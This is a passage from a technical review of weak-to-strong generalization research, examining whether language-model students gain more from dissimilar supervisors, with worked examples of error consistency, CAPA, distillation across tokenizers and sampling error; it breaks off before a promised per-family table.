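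Liang, Wang and colleagues' *Allspark* (2026) uses the same supervisor with students from its own family and others, but the students are never trained. The supervisor, a small model from Thinking Machines Lab called Inkling-Small, learns through reinforcement learning to take turns with a frozen copy of itself in writing a chain of reasoning. A stronger model, the student, then replaces the copy. The two take turns writing the reasoning, and the student gives the answer. The problems were grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

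With this help, the best score of the larger Inkling model rose from 78.1% to 81.6%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 points, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points in its medium-thinking mode and 5.2 in its full-thinking mode. The students from other families gained more, but the comparison favors the assisted runs. When Kimi or Nemotron worked with the supervisor, the procedure ended the reasoning and asked for an answer, even if the model had reached its token limit. Working alone, the student had to stop reasoning and answer without being asked. A student that tends to reason for too long would gain from this change even if the supervisor's help were useless. Nemotron's gains in its two modes also differ by more than Inkling's and Kimi's gains do, although both modes involve the same pair of models.

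### Probabilities over tokens

Written text shows only the tokens the supervisor chose, while the supervisor's probabilities also show what else it might have written at each point and how likely that was. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and learns to match the supervisor's probabilities at every step. This can make the student worse if the supervisor is weaker. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used JustRL-1.5B as the supervisor, a small reasoning model that scores 51.3% on the AIME 2024 math competition. The student, R1-Distill-7B, fell from 56.7% to about 50%.

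Their alternative, Direct On-Policy Distillation, transfers only what reinforcement learning changed in the small model. It uses two versions of the supervisor, one from before that training and one from after. The student writes a response, and at each point the method lists the next tokens that the student considers most likely. For every token *v* on the list, given the text so far *s*, it calculates the shift

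$$r(v) = \log P_{\text{after}}(v \mid s) - \log P_{\text{before}}(v \mid s).$$

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of writing "check" at this point from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowered that of "so" from 0.30 to 0.15. The shifts in natural log probability are about +0.69 and −0.69. They make the student more likely to write "check" and less likely to write "so". The small model is still more likely to write "so" than "check", but that ranking isn't passed on to the student. Tokens that already have a high probability under the student count for more in the update, and a penalty keeps the student close to its original behavior.

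With the same small model as supervisor, R1-Distill-7B now improved to 63.1%. Qwen3-1.7B went from 48.3% to 58.3% and Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6%. The shift helps only where the small model's training taught it something relevant. Qwen3-1.7B did worse when Feng and colleagues trained it on the first 6,000 tokens of each response instead of the first 2,000. They suspect the small model's probabilities become unreliable late in a long response.

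Feng and colleagues count their students as two families, R1-Distill and Qwen3, but the families are related. The 1.5B and 7B R1-Distill models both come from Qwen, and JustRL-1.5B comes from the 1.5B R1-Distill model. Neither close nor distant relatives clearly gained more. R1-Distill-7B gained 6.4 points on AIME 2024 and 8.3 on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-1.7B gained 10.0 and 6.4.

The shared ancestry also means that these models have almost the same vocabulary, which the method needs. The token *v* comes from the student's list, and the formula uses the probability of that exact token under both versions of the small model. If their vocabulary doesn't contain the token, that probability is undefined.

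The difficulty goes away if the small model scores the whole response at once. Each version can split the finished text into its own tokens and calculate the total log-probability. The difference between the two totals is a valid score for a student of any family. But the student then gets a single number for a response of perhaps thousands of tokens, with no indication of which parts to change.

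### One word split two ways

The supervisor's tokenizer might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the student's splits it into "unhapp" and "iness".

With class labels, it doesn't matter if the supervisor and student split words into different tokens. If the supervisor gives an 80% chance that a sentence is sad, the student can learn to give 80% too. The same is true of preferences, since the supervisor chooses between whole replies. With written text, the student's own tokenizer splits the words again, so the student learns to write "unhappiness" as "unhapp" followed by "iness", even if the supervisor's first token was "un".

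Token probabilities don't transfer directly when the two models split words differently. The supervisor has a probability for "un" and another for "happiness" after "un", but the student splits the word into "unhapp" and "iness", so it needs a target for "unhapp" that the supervisor doesn't provide. Liang and colleagues point out that some recent distillation methods work across tokenizers. One way is to find the places where both models end a token at the same character and compare the probabilities they give the text in between. Here that happens only at the end of the word. If the supervisor gives "un" a probability of 0.2 and "happiness" 0.5, the whole word gets 0.10. If the student gives its two tokens 0.25 and 0.8, the word gets 0.20. Training can then lower the student's probability for the word by about half.

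The combined figure loses some information. It can't show whether the student should lower its probability for "unhapp" or for "iness". The supervisor also had probabilities for "kind", "fair" and thousands of other continuations after "un", but the student has no matching point at which to use them. Another approach compares only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, which discards the supervisor's probabilities for the rest. A third sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and matches the sorted lists. This preserves how certain the supervisor is, but not which tokens its probabilities belong to.

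Differences in vocabulary can't directly explain why one family teaches better than another when students learn from class labels, preferences or written text, but they can when students learn from token probabilities. In those experiments, a supervisor from a different family than the student has to give a less detailed signal, which would tend to make such supervisors look worse than they are.

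Tokenizers can still matter indirectly, through text length. Researchers usually set limits in tokens, and the same limit allows more text under a tokenizer that uses longer pieces. Afzali and colleagues dropped examples longer than 512 tokens from Anthropic's preference data, so which examples remain depends on which tokenizer they used to count. In *Allspark*, Kimi and its supervisor together used 7.7% fewer tokens than Kimi alone, but that total adds Inkling tokens to Kimi tokens, so we can't tell from it exactly how much shorter the text was.

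Confidence scores can also depend on token counts. One of the filters that Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested ranks answers by their average log-probability per token. If an answer has a total log-probability of −2, the average is −1 when the tokenizer splits it into two tokens and −0.5 when it splits it into four. Two supervisors with different tokenizers could therefore rank the answers differently and select different training examples, even if they assign every answer the same total log-probability.

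Answer formats cause a similar problem, although this has as much to do with a family's training as with its tokenizer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that Qwen and OLMo models scored 0% on chess puzzles before fine-tuning, often because they didn't write a valid move. Such a student can gain many points just by learning the answer format. Researchers who compare families can reduce these effects by setting limits in characters instead of tokens, and by reporting how often each model answers in the required format.

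## How is the similarity of two models measured?

Models from different developers can make very similar mistakes, so whether two models share a developer is only a rough guide to how similar they are. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to measure similarity directly. Functional measures compare the models' outputs, such as the answers they choose. Representational measures compare the models' activations, which are the numbers each model computes internally as it processes an input.

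### Answers and activations

Outputs are easier to compare across model families than activations. If two models answer the same multiple-choice question, option B means the same thing for both. But the fortieth activation in a Qwen layer has no counterpart in Llama, and the layers may differ in size.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to compare two models' activations, and it works for layers of any size. It calculates how similar one model's activations are for each pair of inputs, does the same for the other model, and checks how well the two sets of similarities match. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses CKA to compare 14 models from eight families.

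CKA scores are hard to interpret. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that CKA can greatly overestimate similarity when the activations have many dimensions and the sample of inputs is small. Similarity scores also depend on the choice of inputs. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares 23 models on four datasets, and the scores from grade-school math problems and from Wikipedia text agree relatively poorly with the others. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of representational measures, finds no measure that is best in every case, although CKA does best on language models.

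Models with seemingly similar representations can also give different outputs, and vice versa, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. In most weak-to-strong experiments, the student learns from the supervisor's outputs and has no access to its activations, so a functional measure is closer to what the student learns from. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reviews some theories of weak-to-strong generalization that instead use a representational measure, the overlap between the two models' main feature directions.

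Most outputs are easy to compare between models. The main exception is next-token probabilities, which *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) can compare only between models that share a tokenizer.

### Error consistency

The simplest functional measure of similarity is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, but this mostly reflects how accurate the models are. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, meaning that whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two models with independent errors that are each 50% accurate agree on only 50%.

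Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. They took Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, and applied it to whether each answer is right or wrong. If the models' accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, independent models would agree on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

of the questions. Subtracting this from the observed agreement gives the agreement beyond chance. That can be at most 1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>, so dividing by this maximum gives

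$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

κ is 1 if the models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, 0 if they agree as often as independent models would, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose a supervisor is right on 80 questions out of 100 and a student on 70, as follows.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
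| Supervisor right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Supervisor wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Both models are right on 62 of the 100 questions (the match with the expected agreement is a coincidence) and both are wrong on 12, so the observed agreement is 0.62 + 0.12 = 0.74. This gives κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 6 questions instead of 12.

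The supervisor can correct the student on the 18 questions that only the supervisor gets right. If κ were 0 and the accuracies stayed the same, there would be 24 such questions. This is the simplest reason to expect a less similar supervisor to be more useful.

Geirhos and colleagues had people and image classifiers identify objects in pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people, 0.07 between a person and the classifier ResNet-50, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and another network, CORnet-S. On line drawings, networks from the same family were more alike on average, but the most similar pair (κ = 0.79) came from different families. All these networks had trained on the same collection of images.

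If two models are equally accurate, κ can also be read as a rate of copying. A κ of 0.3 is what we would see if one model copied the other on 30% of the questions and answered the rest independently. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

The maximum possible κ is lower when the two models differ in accuracy. If the student in the example were wrong on all 20 of the supervisor's errors, the observed agreement would be 0.90, but κ would be only 0.74. If exactly one of the models is perfect, κ is 0 no matter how accurate the other is. Weak-to-strong experiments often pair models of unequal ability, so a low κ may partly reflect the difference in ability.

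### What CAPA adds

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model chose and how confident it was. Goel and colleagues take both into account in their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), written κ<sub>p</sub>. The observed agreement becomes

$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{i} p_1(o_i)\, p_2(o_i).$$

*D* is the set of questions, and *p*₁(*o*ᵢ) and *p*₂(*o*ᵢ) are the probabilities that the two models assign to option *i* of question *x*. Their product is the chance that both models would choose that option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The sum of these products over all options is the chance that the models choose the same answer, and the formula averages this chance over the questions.

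The expected agreement is

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + w\,(1 - \bar{p}_1)(1 - \bar{p}_2), \qquad w = \text{average of } \frac{1}{m_x - 1} \text{ over all questions } x.$$

Here *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, which take the place of accuracy. The product *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ is the chance that independent models are both right, and (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) is the chance that both are wrong. The factor *w* is the average chance that two wrong answers match. For a question with *m*ₓ options, CAPA assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the *m*ₓ − 1 wrong ones, so on a four-option question two wrong answers match a third of the time. κ<sub>p</sub> combines observed and expected agreement in the same way as κ.

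If the 100 questions in the example have four options each, and each model assigns probability 1 to the option it chooses, error consistency is 0.32 whichever wrong options the models choose. CAPA, however, is 0.38 if they choose the same wrong option on all 12 questions that both get wrong, and 0.19 if they do so on only 4 of them.

Goel and colleagues illustrate the effect of probabilities with a pair of two-option questions. One model gives the first option 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, and the other gives it 70% and 60%. The first option is correct only on the first question. Both models are therefore right on the first question and wrong on the second, so their error consistency is 1. CAPA's observed agreement is 0.61 and its expected agreement is about 0.51, which makes κ<sub>p</sub> only 0.21.

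People and models choose some wrong answers more often than others, so the assumption that errors are spread evenly is a simplification. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead use other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. When questions have only two options, this rate is always 100%, so it can't distinguish between pairs of models.

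CAPA distinguishes between different wrong answers, but this has no effect on Goel and colleagues' weak-to-strong tasks, which all have two options and therefore only one wrong answer. If CAPA didn't also use the models' probabilities, it would be identical to error consistency on these tasks. Even with probabilities included, the relationship between similarity and students' gains is much the same under both measures.

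A drawback of using probabilities is that κ<sub>p</sub> then depends on how confident the models are. If a model always assigns 90% probability to its preferred option and is right 90% of the time, two identical copies of it have a κ<sub>p</sub> of only about 0.39 on two-option questions. If both figures are 60%, κ<sub>p</sub> falls to about 0.04. A low κ<sub>p</sub> on a hard task may therefore mean that the models are unsure rather than different, so error consistency is worth reporting as well.

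Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, does not have this problem. It compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two, and is 0 for identical copies even when they are unsure. But it doesn't correct for accuracy, so two very accurate models are a small distance apart even if their few errors have nothing in common, because both give most of the probability to the correct option. When Goel and colleagues used it in place of CAPA, the relationship between model similarity and students' gains was much the same but noisier.

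Free-form answers have no list of options, so they need another approach. Tieman and Markou compare how two models write by checking whether their responses compress better together than separately, after adjusting for length and for which characters they use. Among 38 models, pairs that wrote less alike on open-ended prompts shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest (average partial correlation −0.22), so the method can't replace a comparison on the task itself. But it needs only text, so it is easy to use with models from any family.

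### The task and the version of the student

κ describes two models on a particular set of questions. Goel and colleagues found that it depended mostly on the task, with little variation between the 12 model pairs on any one task. Most of the variation in similarity in their study is therefore not variation between families.

One reason is that questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 95% of them right. On the hard half, the supervisor gets 65% and the student 45%, so their overall accuracies are again 80% and 70%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, they agree on 69.5% of all questions, and κ is about 0.20. Differences in difficulty alone could account for more than half of the 0.32 in the earlier example. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, describes error consistency as measuring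 how far the same items are hard for both.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for difficulty in two collections of test results, one with 72 language models and one with 451. The models' agreement beyond chance was then much smaller than under Goel and colleagues' baseline, and slightly negative for some pairs.

This adjustment can also overcorrect. Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and a correlation appeared only when they added other developers' models.

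Why the two models share an error may not matter for training the student. A wrong label doesn't help on a question the student already gets wrong, whether the question is hard or the models have the same quirk. But the reason does matter to anyone using κ as evidence that two models share something because of their family.

κ also depends on when researchers measure the student. Goel and colleagues compare the fine-tuned supervisor with the student before weak supervision, so that similarity can serve as a prediction of the gain. They acknowledge that this misses knowledge the student has but doesn't yet show in its answers.

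Fine-tuning can move κ in either direction. Suppose training on correct labels raises the example student's accuracy from 70% to 85%. If the supervisor was already right on all 15 questions the student newly gets right, κ rises from 0.32 to 0.62. If the student instead fixes half of the errors it shares with the supervisor and half of its other errors, κ falls to 0.21. Training on the supervisor's own labels would normally raise κ, since it rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor.

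### Sampling error

A different sample of questions would give a somewhat different κ. Goel and colleagues measured similarity on validation sets of 1,000 questions. For the example's κ of 0.32, the simplest formula for the standard error at that sample size gives

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{obs}}(1 - c_{\text{obs}})}{n}} = \frac{1}{0.38} \sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{1000}} \approx 0.036,$$

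or roughly 0.04. This formula is Cohen's original one, and it treats the expected agreement as known, although researchers estimate it from the same questions. Geirhos and colleagues warn that the intervals based on it are wrong and that influential publications still use them. Here the error is small, as a corrected formula gives 0.033. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.38. With only 100 questions, the standard error would be about 0.10.

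Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, rather than a formula, to find the 95% confidence interval for κ. Bootstrapping draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed, and recalculates κ. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 questions and models with accuracies near 75%, and no higher than 90%, because very accurate models make too few errors to compare. Bootstrapping should also work for CAPA.

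The Brain-Score benchmark ranks vision models partly by how closely their errors match people's. It doesn't store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues couldn't resample them. They instead estimated intervals by treating each model as if it copied a share of people's responses. The intervals were so wide that any of the top ten models could have been second. Comparisons between model families could easily have the same problem. If researchers measured two pairs of models on separate sets of 1,000 questions and got values of κ near 0.32, the values would have to differ by about 0.09 to be clearly distinguishable.

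Resampling questions doesn't capture the variation that comes from fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning the same model on a different random half of the data changed about 11% of its predictions. If both versions were 80% accurate on a two-option task, the κ between them would be only about 0.66. For two separately fine-tuned models, 0.66 is therefore a more realistic point of comparison than 1.

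Pairs that share a model are not independent. Tieman and Markou form 703 pairs from 38 models. Each model appears in 37 pairs, so they calculate their intervals by resampling models instead of pairs. Goel and colleagues' 12 pairs come from four supervisors and three students, so an interval that treated the pairs as independent would probably be too narrow.

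## Do students gain more from supervisors less like them?

The main evidence that students gain more from less similar supervisors comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained 12 supervisor–student pairs on 15 tasks. Students gained more where their answers were less similar to the supervisor's, with a strong correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. But similarity varied mainly from task to task, and much less from one pair of models to another, so the result is only weak evidence about which family a supervisor should come from. Gain here is the improvement over the initial student, not PGR.

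### Twelve pairs, 15 tasks

The four supervisors were Google's Gemma-2-2B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Microsoft's phi-2. The three students were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each supervisor taught each student, so three pairs come from a single family and nine cross families. With 15 tasks, this makes 180 training runs. (The paper's setup table lists Llama-3.2-1B as the Llama supervisor. The results are for the 3B model, though, and the 1B model is among the supervisors that the team discarded.)

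The tasks are a subset of those that Burns and colleagues used. They include answering science questions, classifying the sentiment of tweets, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and answering several kinds of questions about passages. For multiple-choice questions, the team kept the correct option and one wrong option picked at random, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

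Each task had 10,000 training examples, 1,000 validation examples and 5,000 test examples. The team split the training examples at random, half for the supervisor and half for the student, and trained both models with LoRA for three epochs using code from EleutherAI.

The students also trained with OpenAI's confidence term. For each example, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f}).$$

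Here *f* is the student's probability, *f*<sub>w</sub> is the supervisor's, and *f̂* is the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no. CE is cross-entropy, which is larger when the student's probability fits the target worse. The weight α rises early in training. Training without the confidence term might give a different relationship between similarity and gain, because in Lang and colleagues' experiments the term helped under one supervisor and hurt under another.

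Goel and colleagues measured similarity with CAPA before training the student on any weak labels. A pretrained model has no built-in way to give yes-or-no answers, so they first trained a small output layer for the student. This initial version's test accuracy is the baseline for the gain.

### What the two correlations mean

A correlation of −1 would mean that all 180 runs lie on a straight line, with gains falling as similarity rises, and 0 would mean no linear trend. Squaring the correlation of −0.85 gives 0.72, so a straight line based on similarity accounts for about 72% of the variance in gains.

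Some of this comes from the supervisor starting out more accurate than the student. If the initial gap in accuracy is large, the student has more to gain from the supervisor's labels, and the two models will probably also give less similar answers. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation that controls for this gap. They predicted each run's gain and its similarity separately from the gap, then correlated the errors of the two predictions.

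The partial correlation was −0.35 (p < 0.01). Its square is about 0.12, so similarity accounts for roughly 12% of the variance in gains that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. For the correlation to shrink this much, the accuracy gap must be closely related to both similarity and gain. If those two correlations had the same magnitude, it would be about 0.88.

The p-value is hard to interpret because the 180 runs are not independent. The 12 runs on each task use the same data, and each model appears in several pairs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation would be about −0.47 to −0.21. If the 12 runs on a task carried no more information than a single run, there would be only 15 data points, and the interval would be −0.74 to 0.22, which includes zero. The right interval is probably between these. Even with 15 data points, the interval for the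 correlation of −0.85 would be about −0.95 to −0.60, which excludes zero.

### Differences between tasks and between families

Goel and colleagues' main chart compares tasks more than families. Each of the 12 supervisor-student pairs has its own line, fitted to its results on the 15 tasks, and in every pair the student tends to gain less on tasks where it is more similar to its supervisor. Both models stay the same along each line, so their families can't explain the trend.

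The chart shows that the Gemma student gains more from the Llama supervisor on tasks where the two models' answers have less in common. But someone choosing a supervisor needs to know whether the student would gain more from Llama than from a smaller Gemma on the same task. The answer could be no even if the trend across tasks is very strong, as in these invented results for one student.

| Task | Supervisor | Similarity | Gain (points) |
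|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Same family | 0.14 | 15 |
| Grammar | Another family | 0.10 | 14 |
| Sentiment | Same family | 0.54 | 4 |
| Sentiment | Another family | 0.50 | 3 |

The correlation between similarity and gain over these four runs is −0.98, but on both tasks the student gains more from the supervisor that is more like it.

Researchers could look for an effect of family in the real data by subtracting each task's average similarity and average gain from its 12 runs and correlating what remains. Goel and colleagues don't report this correlation. It might not be very informative, because little variation in similarity would be left, and some of that would be sampling error. The preference experiment by Afzali and colleagues is the most balanced of those that keep the task and student fixed, and it shows no sign that family matters.

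Similarity scores from different tasks are also hard to compare. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) treats each model's answer as depending on whether a hidden score passes a threshold. The same CAPA value can correspond to different correlations between two models' hidden scores, depending on the models' accuracy. Suppose two equally accurate models give definite answers and have a CAPA of 0.30. By the paper's formula, the correlation between their hidden scores is about 0.45 if both are right half the time, and about 0.63 if both are right 95% of the time. So the models' errors could be more closely linked on an easy task than on a hard one with the same similarity score.

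Goel and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that lower similarity causes larger gains. That would require a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable, which they describe as an open problem.

### Gain is not PGR

Goel and colleagues chose not to use PGR because they doubt that the strong ceiling is a true upper limit, since a student might also learn things that only its supervisor knows. Their experiment therefore does not show that PGR rises as similarity falls.

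The two quantities can behave quite differently. In the following invented example, the student recovers half of the gap on both tasks.

| | Initial student | Weak supervisor | Trained student | Strong ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | 60% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 17 points | 0.5 |
| Easier task | 88% | 90% | 92% | 94% | 4 points | 0.5 |

If the two models are less similar on the harder task, the gain rises as similarity falls while PGR stays the same. The partial correlation doesn't solve this problem, because it controls for the supervisor's initial lead over the student but not for the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, which is the denominator of PGR.

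The overall PGR of about 0.46 is calculated from the paper's average scores, with students recovering 3.3 points of a 7.1-point gap. Averaging the PGRs for individual tasks could give a different result. For example, if there were only two tasks, with gaps of 12.2 and 2.0 points, and students recovered 6.4 and 0.2 points, the average recovery and average gap would still be 3.3 and 7.1 points. But the two PGRs would be 0.52 and 0.10, with an average of 0.31. When scores are averaged over the 12 pairs, the trained students beat their supervisors and fell short of the ceiling on all 15 tasks, so every task had a positive PGR.

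### Evidence on PGR itself

No published study appears to have replicated Goel and colleagues' correlation with other language models, or to have correlated CAPA or error consistency with PGR. The closest work is *Discrepancies are Virtue* by Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), which relates PGR to the overlap between the two models' internal features. They see their results as agreeing with those of Goel and colleagues, although they measure both similarity and success differently.

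Their theory covers models that could both do the task well, where the supervisor makes errors mainly because its own training labels were noisy. The supervisor relies on *d*<sub>w</sub> independent directions in its features, and the overlap with the student's directions amounts to *d*<sub>sw</sub> of them. If both models can represent the task almost perfectly and there are plenty of weak labels, then approximately

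$$\text{PGR} \ge 1 - \frac{d_{sw}}{d_w}.$$

The student copies the supervisor's noise in the directions they share and averages most of it out in the rest.

Dong and colleagues tested this in simulations where the supervisor used 200 directions, the student used 100, and the two shared 10, 50 or 90. For these overlaps, the formula gives minimum PGRs of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. A smaller overlap did lead to a higher PGR, calculated from squared error instead of accuracy. But when the labels had little noise, the student could fail to beat its supervisor, so the advantage of being different depends on what kind of errors the supervisor makes.

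They also ran an experiment in which real models estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. The student was always CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and the supervisors were five ResNets, an older type of image classifier, of different sizes. PGR tended to be higher for supervisors with a lower estimated *d*<sub>sw</sub>/*d*<sub>w</sub>. The design suits a test of different supervisors because it keeps the task and the student fixed, but all five supervisors belong to one family and none is related to CLIP.

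The overlap estimate is flawed because Dong and colleagues matched CLIP's features to each ResNet's with a random matrix, which contains no information about which features correspond. On average, the estimated ratio then equals the student's number of directions divided by the length of the longer feature vector, whatever the features represent. A ResNet with a long enough feature vector would look unlike CLIP even if the two models had learned the same things. The experiment therefore shows that PGR depends on the supervisor, but it is not good evidence that PGR depends on similarity. The simulations don't have this problem because the researchers set the overlap directly.

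A related theory shows that differences between the supervisor and student may not help if the two train on different kinds of examples. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider data with a misleading pattern, such as photographs in which cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. If photographs that break the pattern are equally common in the supervisor's and the student's training data, the student always outperforms its supervisor once it has enough weak labels, and by more if the two models represent the backgrounds differently. If the proportions differ, the student may not improve on its supervisor, however many labels it gets.

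Goel and colleagues split each task's examples at random, so such exceptions should be about equally common in both halves. Their experiment therefore resembles the favorable case. People supervising a future model might have learned from examples quite different from the ones they label for it.

### Results that point the other way

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, kept the student fixed and used many more supervisors. In one experiment, 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B. The researchers used the pretrained models' activations, without any labels, to estimate how much the student could learn that the supervisor could not. The higher this estimate, the more errors the trained student made. The same relationship held when a single text-embedding model learned from 22 others.

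Xue and colleagues measured the trained student's error rather than its gain. On any one task the student always starts from the same accuracy, so a lower error also means a larger gain over the initial student. In these experiments, students gained more from supervisors that could represent more of what the students could learn. This seems to contradict the idea that a supervisor should be unlike its student.

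The two findings may be compatible. Xue and colleagues' measure gives a supervisor a good score if it has the features the student can use, no matter how many others it has. A supervisor with many other features can still be quite unlike the student by Dong and colleagues' ratio, because the shared directions are a small part of the total. Supervisors' ability could also explain some of the result, since more capable supervisors tend to cover more of what the student can learn, and they also make fewer labeling mistakes.

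*CritICL* (2026) found that a supervisor from the same family helped more. Its method builds a bank of material from a small model's failures and uses it to help a larger model as it answers, without training the larger model. In preliminary tests with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, a bank from the other family worked better than ordinary worked examples, and one from the model's own family worked best. Models also failed in much more similar ways within a family than between families.

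This doesn't conflict with the result from Goel and colleagues, because the two methods use the small model's mistakes in opposite ways. In weak-to-strong training, the student is trained to imitate the wrong labels, and it may more easily avoid learning errors it doesn't share. *CritICL* uses the failures as warnings, which are most useful to a model that would otherwise make the same mistakes.

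## Why might an unlike supervisor teach more?

If students gain more from supervisors unlike themselves, there are two likely reasons. The supervisor may know things the student doesn't, so its labels teach the student something new. Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge. Or the supervisor's mistakes may be hard for the student to learn, so the student learns the task but fewer of the errors. The second case is a form of elicitation, because the student's correct answers come from its own pretraining.

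The two reasons predict gains on different questions. Complementary knowledge should help where the student would be wrong even after training on correct labels. Better elicitation should help where the supervisor is wrong but the student has the knowledge to answer correctly. In Goel and colleagues' data, students with a supervisor from another family do no better on either kind of question. Several mathematical theories support the elicitation explanation, but they also describe cases where an unlike supervisor teaches less.

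### Four kinds of question

To separate the two reasons, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of each student, the ceiling model, on correct labels for the same half of the data that the supervisor trained on. They then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether the ceiling model was right, and measured the weakly trained student's accuracy on each group. The table gives averages over the 12 pairs and 15 tasks.

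| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 97.2% | 42.2% |
| Supervisor wrong | 71.9% | 12.2% |

Goel and colleagues credit the 71.9% to elicitation where only the ceiling model is right, because the supervisor can't have supplied those answers. They credit the 42.2% to complementary knowledge where only the supervisor is right, because correct labels weren't enough to bring those answers out. Where both are right, the student's answer could have come from either model's pretraining or from the correct labels the supervisor had seen.

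They attribute most of the 12.2% to chance. Retraining on a different half of the data changes about 11% of answers, and on a two-option question any change to a wrong answer makes it right.

The four groups differ greatly in size. On average, the supervisor was right on 79.2% of questions, the ceiling model on 86.3%, and at least one of them on 89.2%. So the ceiling model alone was right on about 10% of questions, and the supervisor alone on about 2.9%. At the rates in the table, the first group adds roughly 7 points to the student's accuracy and the second only about 1. Elicitation therefore matters much more than complementary knowledge, even if all of the student's 42.2% accuracy on the second group comes from the supervisor.

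Goel and colleagues propose 89.2% as a new estimate of how well the student could do. This is 14.1 points above the initial student, while the ceiling model alone is 11.2 points above it. To reach 89.2%, the student would have to follow the right model every time the two disagreed.

Chance may also explain more of the 42.2% than the 11% figure suggests, because the ceiling model's right and wrong answers can't change at the same rate. If 11% of its right answers became wrong and 11% of its wrong answers became right, its accuracy would fall from 86% to about 78%. But a model trained on another random half of the same data should be about as accurate as the first, so half of the changes must be corrections. These would cover 5.5% of all questions, out of the 13.7% that the ceiling model gets wrong.

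So a second ceiling model, trained on correct labels for the other half of the data, would be right on about 40% of the first one's mistakes without a weak supervisor. That is close to 42.2%. Pooling the two ceiling models would give 91.8%, compared with 89.2% from pooling one of them with the supervisor. These estimates assume that the 11% applies to the larger models as well as the smaller ones.

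The student did much better on questions that only the supervisor got right than on questions that both models got wrong. This could mean that it learned from the supervisor, but the questions that both models got wrong are probably also harder. Training a second ceiling model and scoring it on the same four groups would help settle this. Scoring the initial student would also help, since it may already have known some of the answers attributed in the table to elicitation or to the supervisor.

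The student's results were quite different on its own training questions, where it was right on 59% of the questions that only the supervisor got right and 56% of those that only the ceiling model got right. Each question has two options, so whenever the student was wrong on a question that only the ceiling model got right, it gave the same wrong answer as the supervisor. This happened on about 44% of these training questions, but on only 28% of the corresponding test questions. The student therefore learned many of the supervisor's mistakes on particular examples without repeating them as often on new ones.

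### Does a shared family change the split?

Goel and colleagues list the student's accuracy for each of the 12 pairs but don't average the results by family. The averages in the next table are calculated from their figures. Phi-2 has its own row because none of the students belongs to its family.

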